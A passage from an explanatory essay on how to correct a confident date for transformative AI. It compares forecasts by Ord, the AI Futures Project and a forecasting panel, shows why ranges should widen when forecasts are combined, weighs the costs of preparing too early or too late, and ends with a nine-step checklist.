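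Shrinkage makes sense only if both dates refer to the same event. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be graded, compares what three groups' forecasts refer to. The *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecast was about automated programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was asked about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times their cost.

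If Marta means automated programming, her forecast of 2030 may not conflict with the panel's median of 2050. That median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so the date by which the panel's members see a 50% chance overall would be later than 2050.

Ord's median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and at least doubles the rate of scientific progress. This definition is closer to what Marta means by transformative AI. Moving her date halfway toward his gives 2034 instead of 2040, so changing the reference date matters as much here as changing the weight from 0.5 to about 0.75.

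Two forecasts rarely use identical definitions, so requiring an exact match would almost always rule out shrinkage. A listener can instead ask Marta when she expects AGI as the panel defines it. If she says 2033, three years after her own milestone, he can average that with the panel's 2050 and subtract three years, which gives a date between 2038 and 2039 for her milestone.

### Why the range should widen

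Suppose Marta's 80% range runs from 2028 to 2034. If a listener moves her median to 2040 but keeps the width of her range, he gets 2038 to 2044, which contains neither her date nor the panel's. He would be nearly certain that both were wrong, even though their two forecasts are his only information.

Combining the probabilities is better. Suppose the panel's 80% range is 2034 to 2098, each forecast follows a lognormal distribution, and the listener thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be the better guide. The combined median is 2034, and the 80% range runs from about mid-2028 to 2075. The chance that transformative AI arrives between 2038 and 2044 is only about 9%. The chance that it arrives by 2030 falls from Marta's 50% to a still substantial 26%.

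In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that nearly everyone should have a wide range. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, so someone with a narrow range must assume that most of those who disagree are wrong. Many experts are also less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was 2030, the same as Marta's, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own range runs from about three years to more than a hundred.

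Experts disagree partly because they use different definitions, so their disagreement overstates the real uncertainty. They also have different evidence. METR's researchers, who saw Anthropic's unredacted data, could reasonably have narrower ranges than outsiders, but someone who can't check that data has little reason to be as confident as they are.

Forecasters sometimes widen their ranges in this way themselves. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project forecasters, thought his model was overconfident about automated programming, so he lowered the chance of it arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecasters might become less confident if AI seemed further off, partly because the uncertainty would then be spread over more years.

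### The cost of preparing too soon or too late

How much a correction matters depends on what the listener has to decide. Suppose a government can either set up an agency now to test advanced AI or wait until 2035. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, including any damage from being unprepared.

| | AI arrives in 2030 | AI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 10 | 25 |
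| Wait until 2035 | 200 | 10 |

Preparing too soon costs an extra 15, because the government must keep the agency running and rewrite its rules as the technology changes. Preparing too late costs an extra 190. The government should prepare now if the chance of early arrival is above

15 / (15 + 190) ≈ 7%.

The combined forecast gives a 26% chance of arrival by 2030. If we treat any later arrival as happening in 2045, preparing now has an expected cost of about 21 for the government, compared with 59 for waiting. Moving the median from 2030 to 2034 therefore doesn't change the decision to prepare now. But a listener who added two decades and kept Marta's narrow range would expect transformative AI between 2048 and 2054, put the chance of early arrival near zero, and wait.

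The answer depends heavily on the cost of 200 assigned to being unprepared. If that cost were only 25, the threshold would be 50%, and the government should wait. Preparing too soon can also have drawbacks that the table omits. Ord worries that when a well-known date passes without incident, people will dismiss everyone who mentioned it, which would make later warnings less effective.

For an individual, acting on an early forecast can be the worse mistake. Ord estimates that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value because transformative AI could arrive first. If the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one, it would still do five times as much after losing half its value. He thinks people give up such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete.

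Ord recommends that society as a whole prepare for every plausible date while individuals specialise. Zvi is stricter about individual plans. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that nothing decisive will happen in 2027, or if it assumes that something will and has no fallback.

### A checklist for a confident date

Someone who hears a confident date for transformative AI can use these steps to correct it. They should choose the weight and the multiplier before calculating the corrected date, since it is tempting to adjust them until the answer looks right.

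1. Ask what event the date refers to, and whether it means that the AI could exist, does exist, or is in wide use.
2. Find out whether the date is a median, a single most likely year, or the earliest year the forecaster considers plausible.
3. Ask for an 80% range and the probability that the event will ever happen.
4. Ask whether the forecast assumes that nobody slows development down, and what would count as a slowdown.
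5. Ask for the forecaster's date before any adjustment for overconfidence or unknown problems.
6. Look for graded forecasts by the same person, or by people using the same method, at similar horizons. If there are enough of them, use them to estimate a multiplier for the wait.
7. Find a reference date for the same event from a group that the forecaster didn't choose, and try a second one to see how much the answer moves.
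8. Combine the two sets of probabilities instead of moving a narrow range to a new place.
9. Work out how likely early arrival would have to be to change the decision, and check whether any reasonable correction crosses that threshold. If none does, there is no need to agree on a date.
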